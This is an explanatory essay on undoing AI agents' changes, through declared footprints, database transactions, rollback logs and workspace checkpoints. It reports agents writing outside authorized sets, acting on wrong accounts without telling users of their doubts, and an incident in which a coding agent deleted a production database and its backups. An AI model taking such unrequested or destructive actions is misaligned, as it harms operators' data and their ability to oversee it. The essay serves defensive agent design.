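# Transactions, sagas and compensating actions as a substitute for limiting what AI agents may change

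## Limiting an agent's changes in advance or undoing them afterwards

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and uses tools, such as a database client, a payment service or an email account, that let it change things as well as describe them. Agents make mistakes, and the people who run them can contain the damage in two ways. They can state before a task begins what the agent may change and block everything else, or they can let the agent act, look at what it did and undo what was wrong. The set of things that an action or task may change is its *footprint*. A footprint is *declared* if someone states it beforehand and *recorded* if software observes it while the task runs.

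Suppose a company tells its agent to close a customer's account. The agent changes the value in the customer's row of the billing table from 120 to 0, refunds 120 euros to the customer's card, deletes three files the company kept for the customer at a third-party storage service, and emails the customer to confirm. Every step works, but two customers share a name and the agent has picked the wrong one.

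### The frame problem

To rule out such an accident in advance, someone has to state what closing an account leaves unchanged. Researchers in logic-based artificial intelligence met a general version of this difficulty in the 1960s and named it the frame problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* gives an example with only two actions. Under one formula, painting an object gives it a new color, and under another, moving an object gives it a new position. If someone paints a red object in the house blue and then moves it to the garden, anyone would conclude that a blue object is now in the garden. The formulas imply only that the object is in the garden, because they don't rule out that the move changed its color.

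The obvious fix is to add a *frame axiom* for every property each action leaves unchanged, such as "moving an object doesn't change its color." Since most actions don't change most properties, M actions and N properties require almost M × N axioms. An agent with 40 tools and records with 500 fields would need close to 20,000.

Logicians wanted a default rule that a property keeps its value unless there is evidence to the contrary. Classical logic cannot express this rule, because adding a formula never removes an earlier conclusion, and the default has to give way to exceptions, such as when someone changes an object's colour by moving it into a pot of paint. Later formalisms can handle this, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy the technical problem is more or less settled. Philosophers drew from it a wider problem, still open, of how to tell which consequences of an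 action are relevant when the setting has no fixed boundary. For example, a robot that takes a cup from a cupboard also moves any spoon resting in the cup, and a description that covers only cups would leave out that effect.

### The modifies clause and the frame rule

In program verification, which aims to prove that code meets its specification, the default takes a practical form. A *modifies clause* is a line in a procedure's specification that lists the memory locations the procedure may change. OpenJML, a tool for checking Java programs, uses the keyword *assignable* for it and takes every location that the clause leaves out to be unchanged. The clause gives permission only, so a procedure may leave a listed location as it was. With F for the listed set, the frame condition fits on one line:

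for every x outside F, the value of x after the action = the value of x before it.

The list grows with what the procedure changes, not with the size of the memory, so it avoids the need for M × N axioms. OpenJML enforces a stricter rule than the equation, because it forbids a procedure from assigning to an unlisted location even to write back the value already there.

A proof about a large program also needs to carry what it knows about the rest of memory past each step. That is awkward when two names can refer to the same location, because a write through one name changes what the other name stands for. Separation logic deals with this difficulty. As O'Hearn explains in *Separation Logic* (2019), it extends an older notation, {P} C {Q}, which means that if P holds before command C runs, Q holds afterwards. The new symbol ∗ stands for "and separately": P ∗ R is true if memory splits into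 two parts with no cell in common, one satisfying P and the other R. The *frame rule* is then

from {P} C {Q}, infer {P ∗ R} C {Q ∗ R},

on the condition, which MPI-SWS's *Basics of separation logic* writes out beside the rule, that C modifies no variable that R mentions. R can be any statement about the rest of memory. A proof that looked only at the cells C uses therefore holds in any larger memory too, and the remainder comes through intact.

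O'Hearn illustrates the benefit with a procedure that deletes a binary tree by calling itself on the left half, then on the right half, and then removing the root. Its specification mentions only the tree. The frame rule can be used to prove that the right half is still there after the first call. Without the rule, the specification would also have to state what each call leaves unchanged, which is the frame problem.

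The rule is sound because a valid specification {P} C {Q} guarantees that C touches only the memory P describes and any cells it newly allocates. But nobody has such a proof about a language model's next tool call, so a footprint restricts an agent only if other software checks each call.

### A footprint for closing an account

Say that the customer the company meant has number 2041, and that the agent worked on number 3388. This footprint would have prevented the accident:

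- the balance field in the billing row of customer 2041;
- refunds to the card on record for customer 2041, up to the balance in that row when the task starts;
- the files in customer 2041's folder at the storage service;
- one email to the address on record for customer 2041.

Row 3388 is outside this set, so the frame condition requires it to still hold 120 after the task. A check on each call would have stopped the agent at its first write. The refund, the deletions and the email would also have failed that check.

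The footprint's protection depends almost entirely on the customer number, which someone has to establish independently of the agent's guess. A footprint that read "the customer's billing row" would have let everything through, since the agent would have filled in "the customer" from the same mistaken search. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on 87 tasks from tau-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. The researchers added to each task a second customer with the same name and zip code. When the lookup tool returned that customer first, 13 agents wrote to the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations, mostly without questioning it. Two newer models still did so in about one conversation in five. The researchers then tried a lookup that withheld every account until the user gave a matching street address. Wrong-account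 writes fell to zero, as they had to by design with a truthful user who knew the address, and the check did not reduce the number of tasks completed.

So a coarse footprint that allows any change to customer 2041 and none to anyone else would have been enough here. It would not catch an agent that refunds the right customer money the company does not owe. Catching that error requires the tighter list, which takes much more foresight. Its author must decide whether closing an account includes a refund, whether the files should be deleted or the company has to keep invoices for the tax office, and whether the agent may write to the customer at all.

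*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) illustrates the work involved in specifying in advance what an agent may change. Its benchmark has 201 office tasks with email, calendars and support tickets, each with an explicit set of the writes that the request authorizes. To draw up that set, whoever writes the task has to decide which object the agent may edit, which fields may change, whether it may notify anyone, and whether a linked record in another tool belongs to the request. When asked to reply to a client's complaint, four of the eleven models tested sent the reply and also commented on a linked support ticket without being asked. Across all models and tasks, 15.2 percent of runs contained a write outside the authorized set, as did 12.8 percent of the runs that reached their goal. Much of this comes from ambiguous requests, where the benchmark permits no write until the agent has asked a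 question. On clear requests, the figure for successful runs was 4.1 percent.

People don't always find the boundary clear either. Three annotators judged 106 of the benchmark's candidate writes without seeing its verdicts. A majority gave a definite answer on 78 of them, and that answer matched the benchmark's on 72. The other 28 had no such majority. The office requests were short and the annotators could see each write, whereas someone declaring a footprint has to draw the same line before any write exists.

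The refund is harder to limit in advance, because the footprint caps it at a balance that nobody may have looked up yet. OAuth, the usual standard for letting a program act for a user on web services, grants permission for a kind of action, such as transfers, rather than for one particular transfer. Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond OAuth* that finer permissions would not solve this problem. If a user asks to move a quarter of a bank balance, the amount is unknown until the bank's server reports the balance. In their system, PAuth, each server uses the user's request to derive a formula for the call it should receive, and refers any call that does not fit back to the user. On their benchmark, PAuth accepted all 100 legitimate tasks and blocked all 634 deviant calls.

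That is good evidence that software can derive a tight footprint from a plain-language request if the request is concrete and unambiguous, as Sharma and colleagues assume. An instruction to close an account doesn't meet that condition, because it specifies neither a sum nor a file. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) raises the same doubt about PAuth's approach, and adds that a manipulated prompt may contain requests for more than the user intended.

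A task may also need to go beyond its footprint while it runs. If the customer's card has expired, the refund fails and the agent needs the bank-transfer tool, which the list omits. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, illustrate the dilemma with a coding assistant on GitHub, a site that hosts software projects. To summarize one project's open issues, the assistant needs two read-only tools, but a common type of access token gives it about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, and covers every project the user can reach. A narrower token would be enough for the summary but not for the next request, which is to repair some code. The agent can ask for each extension, but people who get many such requests tend to approve them. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor whose users approved 93 percent of a coding agent's permission prompts. Most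 of those prompts may have deserved approval, but at that rate it seems unlikely that users were weighing each one.

Some mistakes fall inside the footprint, and the frame condition does not rule them out. *Implicit Intelligence* (2026) describes a user who wants less on-screen motion for a video-editing session that ends in two hours. Agents turn on the setting for the whole device and do not arrange to turn it off afterwards. Across ten models, agents had no plan to revert the change in 64 percent of requests that implied a time limit. A footprint that listed the setting would have allowed all of these failures.

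Changes within the footprint may also have effects that its author did not foresee. One of the three files may be a contract that another customer's folder links to, and writing a zero in the billing row may trigger a notice from a program the author has never heard of.

### Acting first and undoing mistakes

Undoing changes afterwards spares the author most of this. The agent acts, software records what changed, a person or another program inspects the record, and the operator undoes whatever was wrong. *Planarian* (2026), a paper on managing the state that agents change, argues for this approach on grounds of usefulness as well as safety. Agents often solve hard problems by trying several plans, some of which fail, so they need to be able to undo changes even when nobody has made a mistake. The unwanted changes covered in the paper include deleted files, wrongly installed packages and incorrect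 database writes. Recovery has to cover remote systems as well as the agent's own machine, and it has to keep the agent's context consistent with both. If the context still records a deletion after the file has been restored, the agent will plan its next step from false information.

Undoing a change can also satisfy the frame condition. If row 3388 goes from 120 to 0 and back to 120, its value is the same before and after the task, so the equation holds. Under OpenJML's stricter rule, the agent would still be at fault because it wrote to the row. This distinction hardly matters for a billing row that nobody read in the meantime, but it matters a great deal for an email, which the recipient may already have read.

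Inspecting changes afterwards has the advantage that the list is short and finite. The account closure left six recorded changes: a row, a refund, three files and an email. Somebody still has to notice that 3388 is the wrong number, and the agent may not help. In a small test, Zhao and colleagues also told 13 of the older agents that an action was reversible and gave them a tool to restore the record. Agents that had previously held back now acted more often. Twelve agents acted even though the search had reported a second matching record, and 11 of those 12 told the user about the doubt in at most half of the runs where they acted. The test is too small to settle much, but an operator is unlikely to undo a mistake that nobody has pointed out.

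For the wrongly closed account, the company can put 120 back in its own billing table, and a database transaction might have kept the change from taking effect. But the refund has gone to a bank, the files were on another company's servers, and the email is in the customer's inbox. For these, the operator may have nothing better than a compensating action, a new step meant to cancel the effects of an earlier one. How far can tools for undoing changes, and holding back actions nobody can undo, replace a declared footprint when agents send messages, move money and delete data in systems their operators do not own?

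## What a database transaction can undo

A transaction is a group of database operations that takes effect completely or not at all. A program opens one with a begin command, reads and writes data, and then either *commits*, which makes the changes permanent, or *aborts*, which removes them. If the company's agent had changed the billing row inside a transaction, and somebody had noticed the wrong customer number before the commit, an abort would have restored the 120.

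In 1983 Haerder and Reuter, in *Principles of Transaction-Oriented Database Recovery*, listed four properties that a transaction needs and gave them the acronym ACID:

- *Atomicity*: either all of a transaction's changes reach the database or none do.
- *Consistency*: a transaction that commits leaves the database in a legal state, meaning one that satisfies the rules its designers laid down.
- *Isolation*: other transactions running at the same time cannot see what happens inside it.
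- *Durability*: once a transaction has committed, its results survive any later malfunction.

A transaction can leave a database consistent but wrong. *The Problem*, the opening chapter of a textbook by Bernstein, Hadzilacos and Goodman, gives the example of a bank database with a field that must equal the sum of all balances. An agent could close the wrong account and still satisfy this rule by updating the total correctly, because the rule allows any customer's balance to be zero. *Centralized Recovery*, a later chapter, lists faulty programs and data-entry errors among the problems that recovery cannot solve automatically.

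People often find such mistakes in time. *The Recovery Manager of the System R Database Manager*, by Gray, McJones and colleagues, describes an experimental IBM database of the 1970s on which about 97 percent of transactions succeeded. Nearly all the others failed because a user entered something wrong or cancelled. At one transaction per second, that came to about two rollbacks a minute.

### Rolling back the billing row

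To restore an old value, the database must still have it. It therefore keeps a *log*, a file to which it adds an entry for every change, giving the transaction, the item, the old value and the new value. Suppose the agent's transaction, T1, takes the balance of customer 3388 from 120 to 0 in two writes, by way of 100. The log then contains three entries:

| Entry | Transaction | Item | Old value | New value |
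|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | T1 | (begin) | | |
| 2 | T1 | balance, row 3388 | 120 | 100 |
| 3 | T1 | balance, row 3388 | 100 | 0 |

Rollback then works as follows:

1. Someone sees that 3388 is the wrong customer, and the program issues an abort.
2. The database looks up T1's most recent entry, number 3, and writes its old value, 100, into the row.
3. It moves back to entry 2 and writes 120.
4. It reaches entry 1, where T1 began, marks T1 as aborted and lets other transactions use the row again.

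If the database had gone through the entries from first to last, it would have written 120 and then 100, leaving the customer 20 euros short.

The log entry for a change must also reach permanent storage before the changed row does, a rule called *write-ahead logging*. A database usually changes a row in memory first and copies it to disk later. If the changed row reached the disk before its log entry, a power cut between the two writes would wipe the memory and leave a 0 on the disk, with no record of the 120. *Write-Ahead Logging (WAL)*, a current Postgres Pro manual page, states the same rule for the files that hold tables and indexes.

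In System R, a transaction committed the moment its commit record was written to the log on disk. After a crash, the database reads the log, repeats any missing changes from transactions that have a commit record, and undoes the changes from those that don't. A single disk write therefore determines whether all of a transaction's changes are kept or undone, however many rows they affect.

A crash may also interrupt the rollback. Writing 120 into a row twice does no harm, but some logs record an operation, such as "subtract 20," instead of the two values, and adding 20 back twice would leave the customer with too much. *ARIES*, a recovery method by Mohan, Haderle and colleagues that IBM built into several products, prevents this by stamping each page of data with the number of the last log entry applied to it. It also logs every step of the undo and never undoes those steps, so repeated crashes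 cannot trap the rollback in a loop.

A program can undo only part of a transaction by setting a *savepoint* partway through and later returning to it. Gray and colleagues give the example of a ticket agent who books a journey of several flights, finds that one is full and backs up to the last acceptable leg. Savepoints would suit an AI agent that tries one plan after another, as long as all the plans consist of database operations.

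Keeping the log adds a modest amount of work. Gray and colleagues reported that it typically required less than 5 percent more instructions and, for transactions of some 50 low-level operations, about 20 percent more disk traffic.

### A footprint recorded as it arises

The database can undo T1 without a footprint declared in advance, because programs can reach the rows only by sending it requests, and it logs each write as it carries it out. When T1 ends, its log entries are a complete list of what it changed in the database. For the mistaken closure, this recorded footprint is one field in row 3388. An abort undoes all of T1's changes by restoring the items on the list.

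To run transactions concurrently without interference, a database must determine which items each one reads and which it writes. *The Transaction Concept* (Gray, 1981) describes systems that guessed both sets in advance and delayed any transaction whose sets conflicted with those of one already running. IBM's IMS, apparently the first to do this, abandoned the method in 1973. The usual alternative is to lock each item when a transaction first uses it, so the two sets are built up as the transaction runs. Gray considered locking simpler and more efficient.

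This is a precedent for replacing declared footprints with recorded ones, but only for scheduling. IMS used declarations to decide *when* a transaction could run, and locks can do that without knowing in advance what the transaction will touch. Locks don't restrict which items a transaction may touch. If the agent asks for row 3388 and no other transaction is using it, the agent gets it, whereas a footprint limited to customer 2041 would have blocked the request.

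### Why other transactions have to wait

Restoring the row is not enough if another program has already used the wrong value. Suppose the database let other transactions read T1's change to row 3388 while T1 was still open. A nightly program, T2, reads the balance of 0 and marks the customer's subscription as ended. Then T1 aborts and the balance returns to 120. T2 has acted on a balance that the database now treats as never having existed, so T2 must also abort, and so must any transaction that read what T2 wrote. *The Problem* calls this a *cascading abort*.

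If T2 has already committed, the database has no good option. Leaving T2 alone means accepting a decision based on a false reading, and aborting it breaks the promise that committed changes are permanent. The way out is to delay T2's commit. An execution is *recoverable* if every transaction that commits does so only after every transaction it read from has committed:

if T2 reads from T1 and T2 commits, then T1 commits before T2 does.

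Transaction T2 "reads from" transaction T1 if T2 reads an item that T1 wrote, T1 had not aborted by then, and any transaction that wrote the item in between had already aborted.

Recoverability removes the dilemma, but one abort can still force any number of other transactions to abort. Databases therefore usually go further and let a transaction read only committed values. By default, a query in PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, never reads another transaction's uncommitted data.

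Hiding uncommitted values from readers doesn't stop other transactions from overwriting them. Suppose that after the agent writes 0, a clerk's transaction sets the same balance to 150 without reading it first. If the agent's transaction then aborts and the database restores the old value from the agent's log entry, the balance returns to 120 and the clerk's update is lost. The balance should be 150, as it would have been if the agent's transaction had never taken place. If the clerk's transaction then aborts too, the result is worse, because the database restores the old value from the clerk's log entry, which is the agent's mistaken 0.

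The database can prevent this by making the clerk's write wait until the agent's transaction has ended. *The Problem* calls an execution *strict* if it delays both reads and writes in this way. In a strict execution, restoring the old values always gives the right result. System R enforced the delay by having each transaction hold exclusive locks on everything it had changed until it committed or finished undoing its changes.

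This waiting is tolerable when transactions are short, and those Gray had in mind lasted a second or two. An AI agent may pause for longer between two writes, while the model works out its next step or a person reviews an approval request, and every other program that needs to change row 3388 has to wait too. Larger transactions also *deadlock* more often, which means that two of them each wait for the other and the database has to abort one. Gray cites an analysis in which the number of deadlocks rises with the fourth power of transaction size, so doubling the size would produce sixteen times as many.

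A database could instead let every transaction read freely and record which transactions relied on which values. Gray describes such a proposal by Davies and Bjork, two IBM researchers. Their database would have kept every old value and the chain of dependencies, so that when an error was found, even long afterward, the correction could be carried through to each transaction that had used the bad value. That would have helped with mistakes like the agent's. But the bookkeeping discouraged most people who looked at it, and Graham Wood, at the University of Newcastle, showed that the dependency information grows exponentially.

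### Unprotected, protected and real actions

Everything so far concerns values in a database, but Gray's paper also covers actions of other kinds. It divides them into three classes according to what an abort requires:

- An *unprotected* action needs no undoing. Gray's examples include operations on temporary files.
- A *protected* action is one that the system can undo, and must undo if the transaction aborts. Changing a row is the standard case.
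- A *real* action cannot be undone once it is done. Gray mentions cash dispensers and airplane wings, and counts the commit of a transaction as a real action too.

Since no rollback can put cash back into a dispenser, Gray's rule for real actions is to postpone them until the transaction has committed.

In the account closure, changing the billing row is a protected action. Writing the customer's number to a scratch file would be an unprotected one. For the company's database, the refund and the email are real actions. Lindsay, in *Jim Gray at IBM*, includes messages outside the database system in this class. The three file deletions are also real actions, even if the storage company can reverse them in its own systems. The same step can be protected for whoever runs the system where it happens but real for everybody else. Gray describes a similar case in which a travel agent books flights,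 cars and hotels. To the customer the trip is one transaction, but each booking is a finished transaction with an airline or a hotel, and the travel agent cannot abort it alone.

Gray lists ordinary message operations as protected, by which he means messages that the transaction system itself stores and delivers, so that it can withhold them if the transaction aborts. System R's programs instead wrote to users' terminals through the operating system, so a program could report a completed transfer and the database could then roll the transfer back. Gray and colleagues called this "a major design error" and concluded that the log should contain the outgoing messages and that the commit procedure should control their delivery. An AI agent that updates a table with one tool and sends email with another has the same problem.

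Gray still made this distinction decades later. In an interview with The Register, *Deconstructing databases with Jim Gray*, he said that things are reversible as long as they stay inside the system. A computer can flip a magnetic pole on a disk and flip it back, but nobody can undrill a hole in a piece of metal.

### After the commit

A database can't roll back an action after its transaction commits, even if the action is protected. If an employer has underpaid someone and the payment has committed, Gray's remedy is to run another transaction that pays the difference. He calls this a compensating transaction. Haerder and Reuter explain that every committed transaction is correct by definition, so the database has no procedure for retracting a wrong one. The company would have to run a new transaction that gives customer 3388 the 120 euros again.

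By then the database may no longer have the figure. A log cannot grow forever, and *Centralized Recovery* describes which entries recovery doesn't need, including the entry for any committed value that a later committed transaction has overwritten. Once the agent's 0 commits, recovery no longer needs the entry that recorded the 120. Gray and colleagues mention systems that keep undo records in a separate log and discard them at commit. The company can still find the old balance if it has a backup or a table of past changes, but rollback doesn't require either. Gray points out that bookkeepers avoided this problem long before computers by correcting errors with new entries and never altering old ones, which leaves the old figure on the page.

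The timing of the commit therefore matters a great deal for an agent's changes. If the agent's database tool commits each statement separately, no one can inspect a change while it can still be rolled back. If the tool keeps the transaction open until a person has looked, the change can still be rolled back, but every row the agent has changed stays locked until then. A check by another program, which might take a fraction of a second, fits into a transaction far more easily than a check by a colleague who may not be available.

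### Conditions for a complete undo

An abort removes all trace of a transaction only under four conditions, and an AI agent can break each of them.

*The Problem* requires every operation through which one transaction can affect another to go through the database. An agent with command-line access to the database server could overwrite the underlying files directly, and the log would not record the change.

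Undoing a transaction requires the old values, which System R kept in its log. The log could be kept in duplicate, and Gray and colleagues estimated that both copies would fail together about once in 1,000 years. In roughly 25 years of combined service at various sites, almost all the unrecoverable losses they knew of came from operating mistakes, such as neglecting to make backup copies, or from bugs in the software that copied and restored disks. An AI agent with administrator rights can also make operating mistakes, including deleting the log.

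*Nobody uses the changes before commit.* Some databases relax this rule to reduce waiting. Lindsay describes a setting, *dirty read*, that lets a transaction read the uncommitted changes of others. PostgreSQL makes an exception for the counters that generate serial numbers, whose changes are visible to everyone immediately and remain if the transaction aborts. If an agent creates an invoice and then rolls it back, the next invoice may skip a number.

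An abort can fully undo a transaction only if all the affected state is inside the system. *The Problem* describes a user who reads the output of an unfinished transaction on a screen and types something based on it into another transaction. If the first transaction aborts, the second should abort too, but the database has no record of the link between them because the user carried the information from one to the other. An AI agent can do the same when it reads a balance of 120 from the billing table into the model's context and passes the number to a payment service. An abort can restore the row, but it doesn't remove the number from the context or reverse the payment.

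The textbook's remedy is to hold back a transaction's output until it commits, so that users see only results that will last. According to the chapter, this fails when the transaction shows the user something and then asks for input, because the user would have to answer without seeing the question. Agents usually work this way, choosing each step after reading the result of the previous one, so the database cannot withhold a transaction's results from the agent running it.

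## Checkpoints of an agent's workspace

A coding agent edits files, installs packages and starts programs. Most of its changes don't pass through a database, and no log records the old value of everything it touches. Developers instead rely on *checkpoints*, which are saved copies of a system's state that can be restored later. Restoring a checkpoint doesn't require a list of the agent's changes, because the software puts back whatever the copy contains. It doesn't undo changes to anything outside the copy.

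### What a checkpoint can contain

Suppose that before closing the account, the company's agent prepares some files on its own machine. It rewrites an export script with its editing tool, runs a shell command that moves a folder of invoices, and leaves a Python session open with the customer's record loaded. How much of this a restore reverses depends on what the checkpoint captured:

- *Conversation state*: the messages and tool results that the model works from. Restoring it takes the agent back to an earlier point in its task, but the script, the invoices and the Python session stay as they are. *Planarian* puts the checkpoints of LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, in this class.
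- *Tracked files*: earlier versions of the files that the agent changed with its editing tools. The old script comes back, but the invoices remain in the wrong folder.
- *The whole file system*: everything on a disk or in a container, whichever program changed it. The invoices come back too. File systems such as Btrfs and ZFS take these snapshots quickly because they don't copy the files. They leave the existing blocks of data alone and write later changes elsewhere, a technique called *copy-on-write*.
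- *Process memory*: the contents of running programs, including their variables and open files. The Python session returns to its earlier state.
- *A virtual machine*: a simulated computer with its own operating system and all the programs running on it.

A checkpoint that seems broader doesn't always include everything a narrower one saves. For example, a snapshot from Firecracker, a program that runs small virtual machines, saves the machine's memory but not its disk, which needs a separate snapshot.

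### The checkpoint features of coding agents

The checkpoints that come with coding agents mostly cover files and the conversation. According to Anthropic's documentation, its coding agent Claude Code saves a checkpoint before every user prompt, and the user can later restore the code, the conversation or both. Claude Code tracks only the edits it makes with its file-editing tools, so rewinding doesn't bring back a file that it deleted or moved with a shell command. Rewinding also doesn't undo most edits by subagents, which the main agent starts, and it skips files that the project reaches through links. Claude Code keeps file snapshots for the 100 most recent checkpoints in a session and by default deletes them about 30 days after the session last saved one. Anthropic advises users to keep using version control such as Git for a permanent history of a project's files.

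Checkpoints in the code editor VS Code have similar limits. According to Microsoft's *Review and revert agent changes*, restoring a checkpoint returns the affected workspace files to their earlier state and removes the later part of the chat. It doesn't reverse terminal commands, network requests, deployments or changes in external services.

Some tools save more. The coding agent Cline keeps a second Git repository beside the project's own and saves the project's files there after every tool use, including shell commands, according to Cline's *Checkpoints*. Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, also uses a second repository and saves the project before a tool modifies files. The feature is off by default, according to Google's *Checkpointing*. Replit hosts entire development environments, and its *Checkpoints and Rollbacks* lists installed packages and the database among the things a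 checkpoint captures. A rollback restores the database only if the user selects an extra option, which covers only the development database. The production database, which holds real customers' data, has a separate recovery procedure.

Cline's documentation also argues for undo in place of advance limits. It says that checkpoints make it practical to approve the agent's actions automatically, because the user can roll them back, and that the cost of a mistake "drops to nearly zero." This is fair for a bad edit in a project folder. But Cline also recommends approving commands automatically, and its snapshots hold only the project's files, so checkpoints would not reduce the damage from a command that deletes a database on another server.

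### Restoring files and memory together

A checkpoint that covers files but not memory can leave the two inconsistent. If the company restores the script and the invoices while the Python session keeps running, the session still holds data from after the checkpoint and may write the discarded changes back to disk the next time it saves. Restoring only the session leaves its memory referring to files that have changed since the checkpoint.

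*DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports that two widely used coding agents, SWE-agent and OpenHands, reset a project's files with Git but don't save the running process. An agent framework can rebuild the lost memory by restarting and repeating every earlier command, but this took about 14 seconds per restore in the paper's tests.

That is too slow for agents that solve a problem by *tree search*, which means trying several next steps, following the promising ones and backing up from the rest. Such an agent may need a checkpoint after nearly every action. Dong and colleagues found that a typical step changes about 12 percent of process memory and 0.005 percent of the file system, so DeltaBox saves only what has changed since the previous checkpoint.

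It takes a checkpoint in the pause after an action, while the agent waits for the model's next reply:

1. DeltaBox makes the current layer of file changes read-only and places an empty writable layer on top. Later edits go into the new layer, so the old versions survive underneath.
2. It *forks* the agent's process, creating a second process that shares the first one's memory until either of them writes to it. The copy stays frozen as a template.
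3. In the background, it writes a slower copy of the process to disk in case it later has to discard the template to save memory.

To restore the checkpoint, DeltaBox stops the current process, switches back to the file layers recorded with the checkpoint and forks the frozen template. The new process continues from the instruction after the checkpoint. It receives no command until its files and memory are both restored, so it can't act while they are mismatched.

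Dong and colleagues give general ranges for the times in the first two rows of the table. The times in the other rows are averages they measured on recorded searches through real software bugs. E2B and CubeSandbox are existing systems that run agents in virtual machines.

| Method | What it captures | Checkpoint | Restore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Btrfs or LVM snapshot | Files | 10–100 ms | 10 ms–1 s |
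| Firecracker snapshot | Virtual machine's memory | 200 ms–2 s | 120–700 ms |
| E2B | Virtual machine's files and memory | 1,072 ms | 425 ms |
| CubeSandbox | Virtual machine's files and memory | 840 ms | 644 ms |
| DeltaBox | Task's files and agent's process | 10.8 ms | 1.9 ms |

The 10.8 milliseconds add no noticeable delay, since the model takes longer than that to reply. In replays of twelve searches, saving and restoring state took 41.5 percent of the running time on E2B and 46.3 percent on CubeSandbox, compared with 1 to 2 percent on DeltaBox.

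DeltaBox is this fast partly because it restores only the agent's process and the files in the task's repository, inside a virtual machine that keeps running. The checkpoint doesn't include the machine's operating system or its other files, so a rollback won't undo an agent's change to a system-wide setting.

*Planarian* covers more of the disk, because it takes a ZFS snapshot of everything in the container where the agent's tools run. It also avoids a slowdown that occurs when an agent rolls back often. Like DeltaBox, it saves processes with a Linux tool called CRIU, which can save only the memory that the operating system has marked as changed. After a restore, however, all of the memory is marked as changed, so the next checkpoint is a full copy. *Planarian* clears the marks just before the restored process resumes. With 8 gigabytes of memory in use, this made the first checkpoint after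 a rollback 11 times faster.

Its researchers also replayed recorded agent runs with a checkpoint after each tool call. The checkpoints added 1 percent to the completion time of nine system-administration tasks, compared with 20 percent for full copies. On 16 software building and configuration tasks, they added less than 3 percent, compared with 59 percent. With delays this small, there is little reason to save an agent's local state only occasionally.

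Frequent checkpoints can also help an agent do better work if it remembers what it tried. After a rollback, *Planarian* keeps the conversation and adds a description of the restored state and of what happened on earlier attempts from that point. In a Mario game limited to 100 steps, an agent with these tools scored 15 times as much as one without them. The ratio was 1.4 in both Flappy Bird and a simplified version of Minecraft. An agent that took snapshots but never rolled back also beat the one without the tools, possibly because the snapshots altered the games' timing, so some of the gain didn't come from undoing mistakes.

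### What a restore erases and what it misses

Aborting a transaction leaves everyone else's changes in place, but restoring a checkpoint returns everything it covers to an earlier state. If the company restored its whole billing database from that morning's snapshot, row 3388 would hold 120 again, but the records of every payment other customers had made since then would be lost. Replit warns its users that a rollback removes all changes made after the checkpoint. Users can roll forward to a later checkpoint, but that restores the mistake along with the good work.

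Choosing the restore point more precisely reduces the loss. Railway, a company that hosts applications and databases, offers point-in-time recovery, which archives a database's write-ahead log and can restore the database to any moment in the archived period. A customer could return to the second before an agent's mistake but would still lose whatever came afterwards. Restoring one of Railway's ordinary backups also deletes any newer backups, which can leave fewer ways to correct a bad restore, although Railway keeps the volume that was replaced.

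Tracking only the agent's own edits protects other people's work better than taking a full snapshot. According to Cursor's documentation as of July 2025, its coding agent's checkpoints record the agent's changes but not manual edits. A program that tracks only changes made with its own editing tools will leave most of a colleague's files alone when it restores, but, like Claude Code, it will miss changes the agent made by other means, such as shell commands. A full snapshot captures those changes, but restoring it overwrites the colleague's work.

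A workspace that nobody else uses avoids this trade-off. DeltaBox gives each branch of a search its own process and its own writable layer of files, so rolling back one branch leaves the others untouched. *Planarian* requires the agent's local tools to run in a sandbox, an isolated environment, and saves the files and processes that fall within the sandbox's boundary. Someone has to set that boundary before the agent starts, and other software has to enforce it. The sandbox is in effect a very coarse declared footprint that allows any change inside it and none outside it, except through calls to outside services.

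Checkpoints also cannot undo the agent's calls to outside systems. Restoring a checkpoint of the agent's machine would bring back the export script, the invoices and the Python session, but it would not reverse the account closure, which changed only other systems. An agent that no longer remembers sending the email might also send it again. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that DeltaBox does not undo remote changes. They suggest that operations such as writes to a remote database need a transaction in the service itself, outputs that the system holds back, or compensating actions. *Planarian* uses compensating actions, so its faster checkpoints improve only local recovery.

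### Where the undo data is stored

An undo also depends on *undo data*, meaning anything that must survive for the undo to work, such as logs, old values, snapshots and backups. An agent can destroy this data too. Gemini CLI keeps its snapshots in the user's home directory, so an agent whose shell commands run with the user's full permissions could delete a project and its checkpoints with one careless command. DeltaBox stores its saved processes and file layers on the virtual machine's disk, so their safety depends on the permissions of the agent's account inside that machine.

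PocketOS, which makes reservation and payment software for car-rental businesses, lost a database and its backups in this way in April 2026. *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds*, in Tom's Hardware, relates the account of PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane. The company was using Cursor's agent with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 for a routine task in its staging environment, a version of the system for testing. The agent ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab's post on Railway's blog, reproduces the request, a single call to the volumeDelete operation with the volume's identifier. The volume held the production database, and Railway stored the volume's backups there too, so the call deleted both.

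Cursor's checkpoints didn't help, since they cover changes to the codebase. PocketOS still had a three-month-old full backup, and Crane helped customers reconstruct later bookings from payment histories, calendars and email confirmations. After several days, Railway recovered a more recent backup and PocketOS returned to normal, according to the AI Incident Database's *Here we go again* (2026).

That backup apparently came from storage the agent could not access. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, Railway customer docrocket-mad cites the company's blog post as saying that Railway keeps off-site "disaster backups" of database volumes even for customers who have set up no backups. But PocketOS couldn't restore from these itself, and it had little reason to count on them. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's support forum, another customer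 asked for any surviving copy of a volume deleted on April 13, less than two weeks earlier. An employee replied that the call deletes a volume immediately and permanently. The 48-hour recovery period in the documentation applied only to deletions through Railway's dashboard.

Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* reports that Railway has since extended that two-day recovery period to every deletion. An agent can still call volumeDelete, but the data can be restored within that time. This would have saved PocketOS, where the loss was obvious at once. It would be less useful for a volume that nobody opens until the following week.

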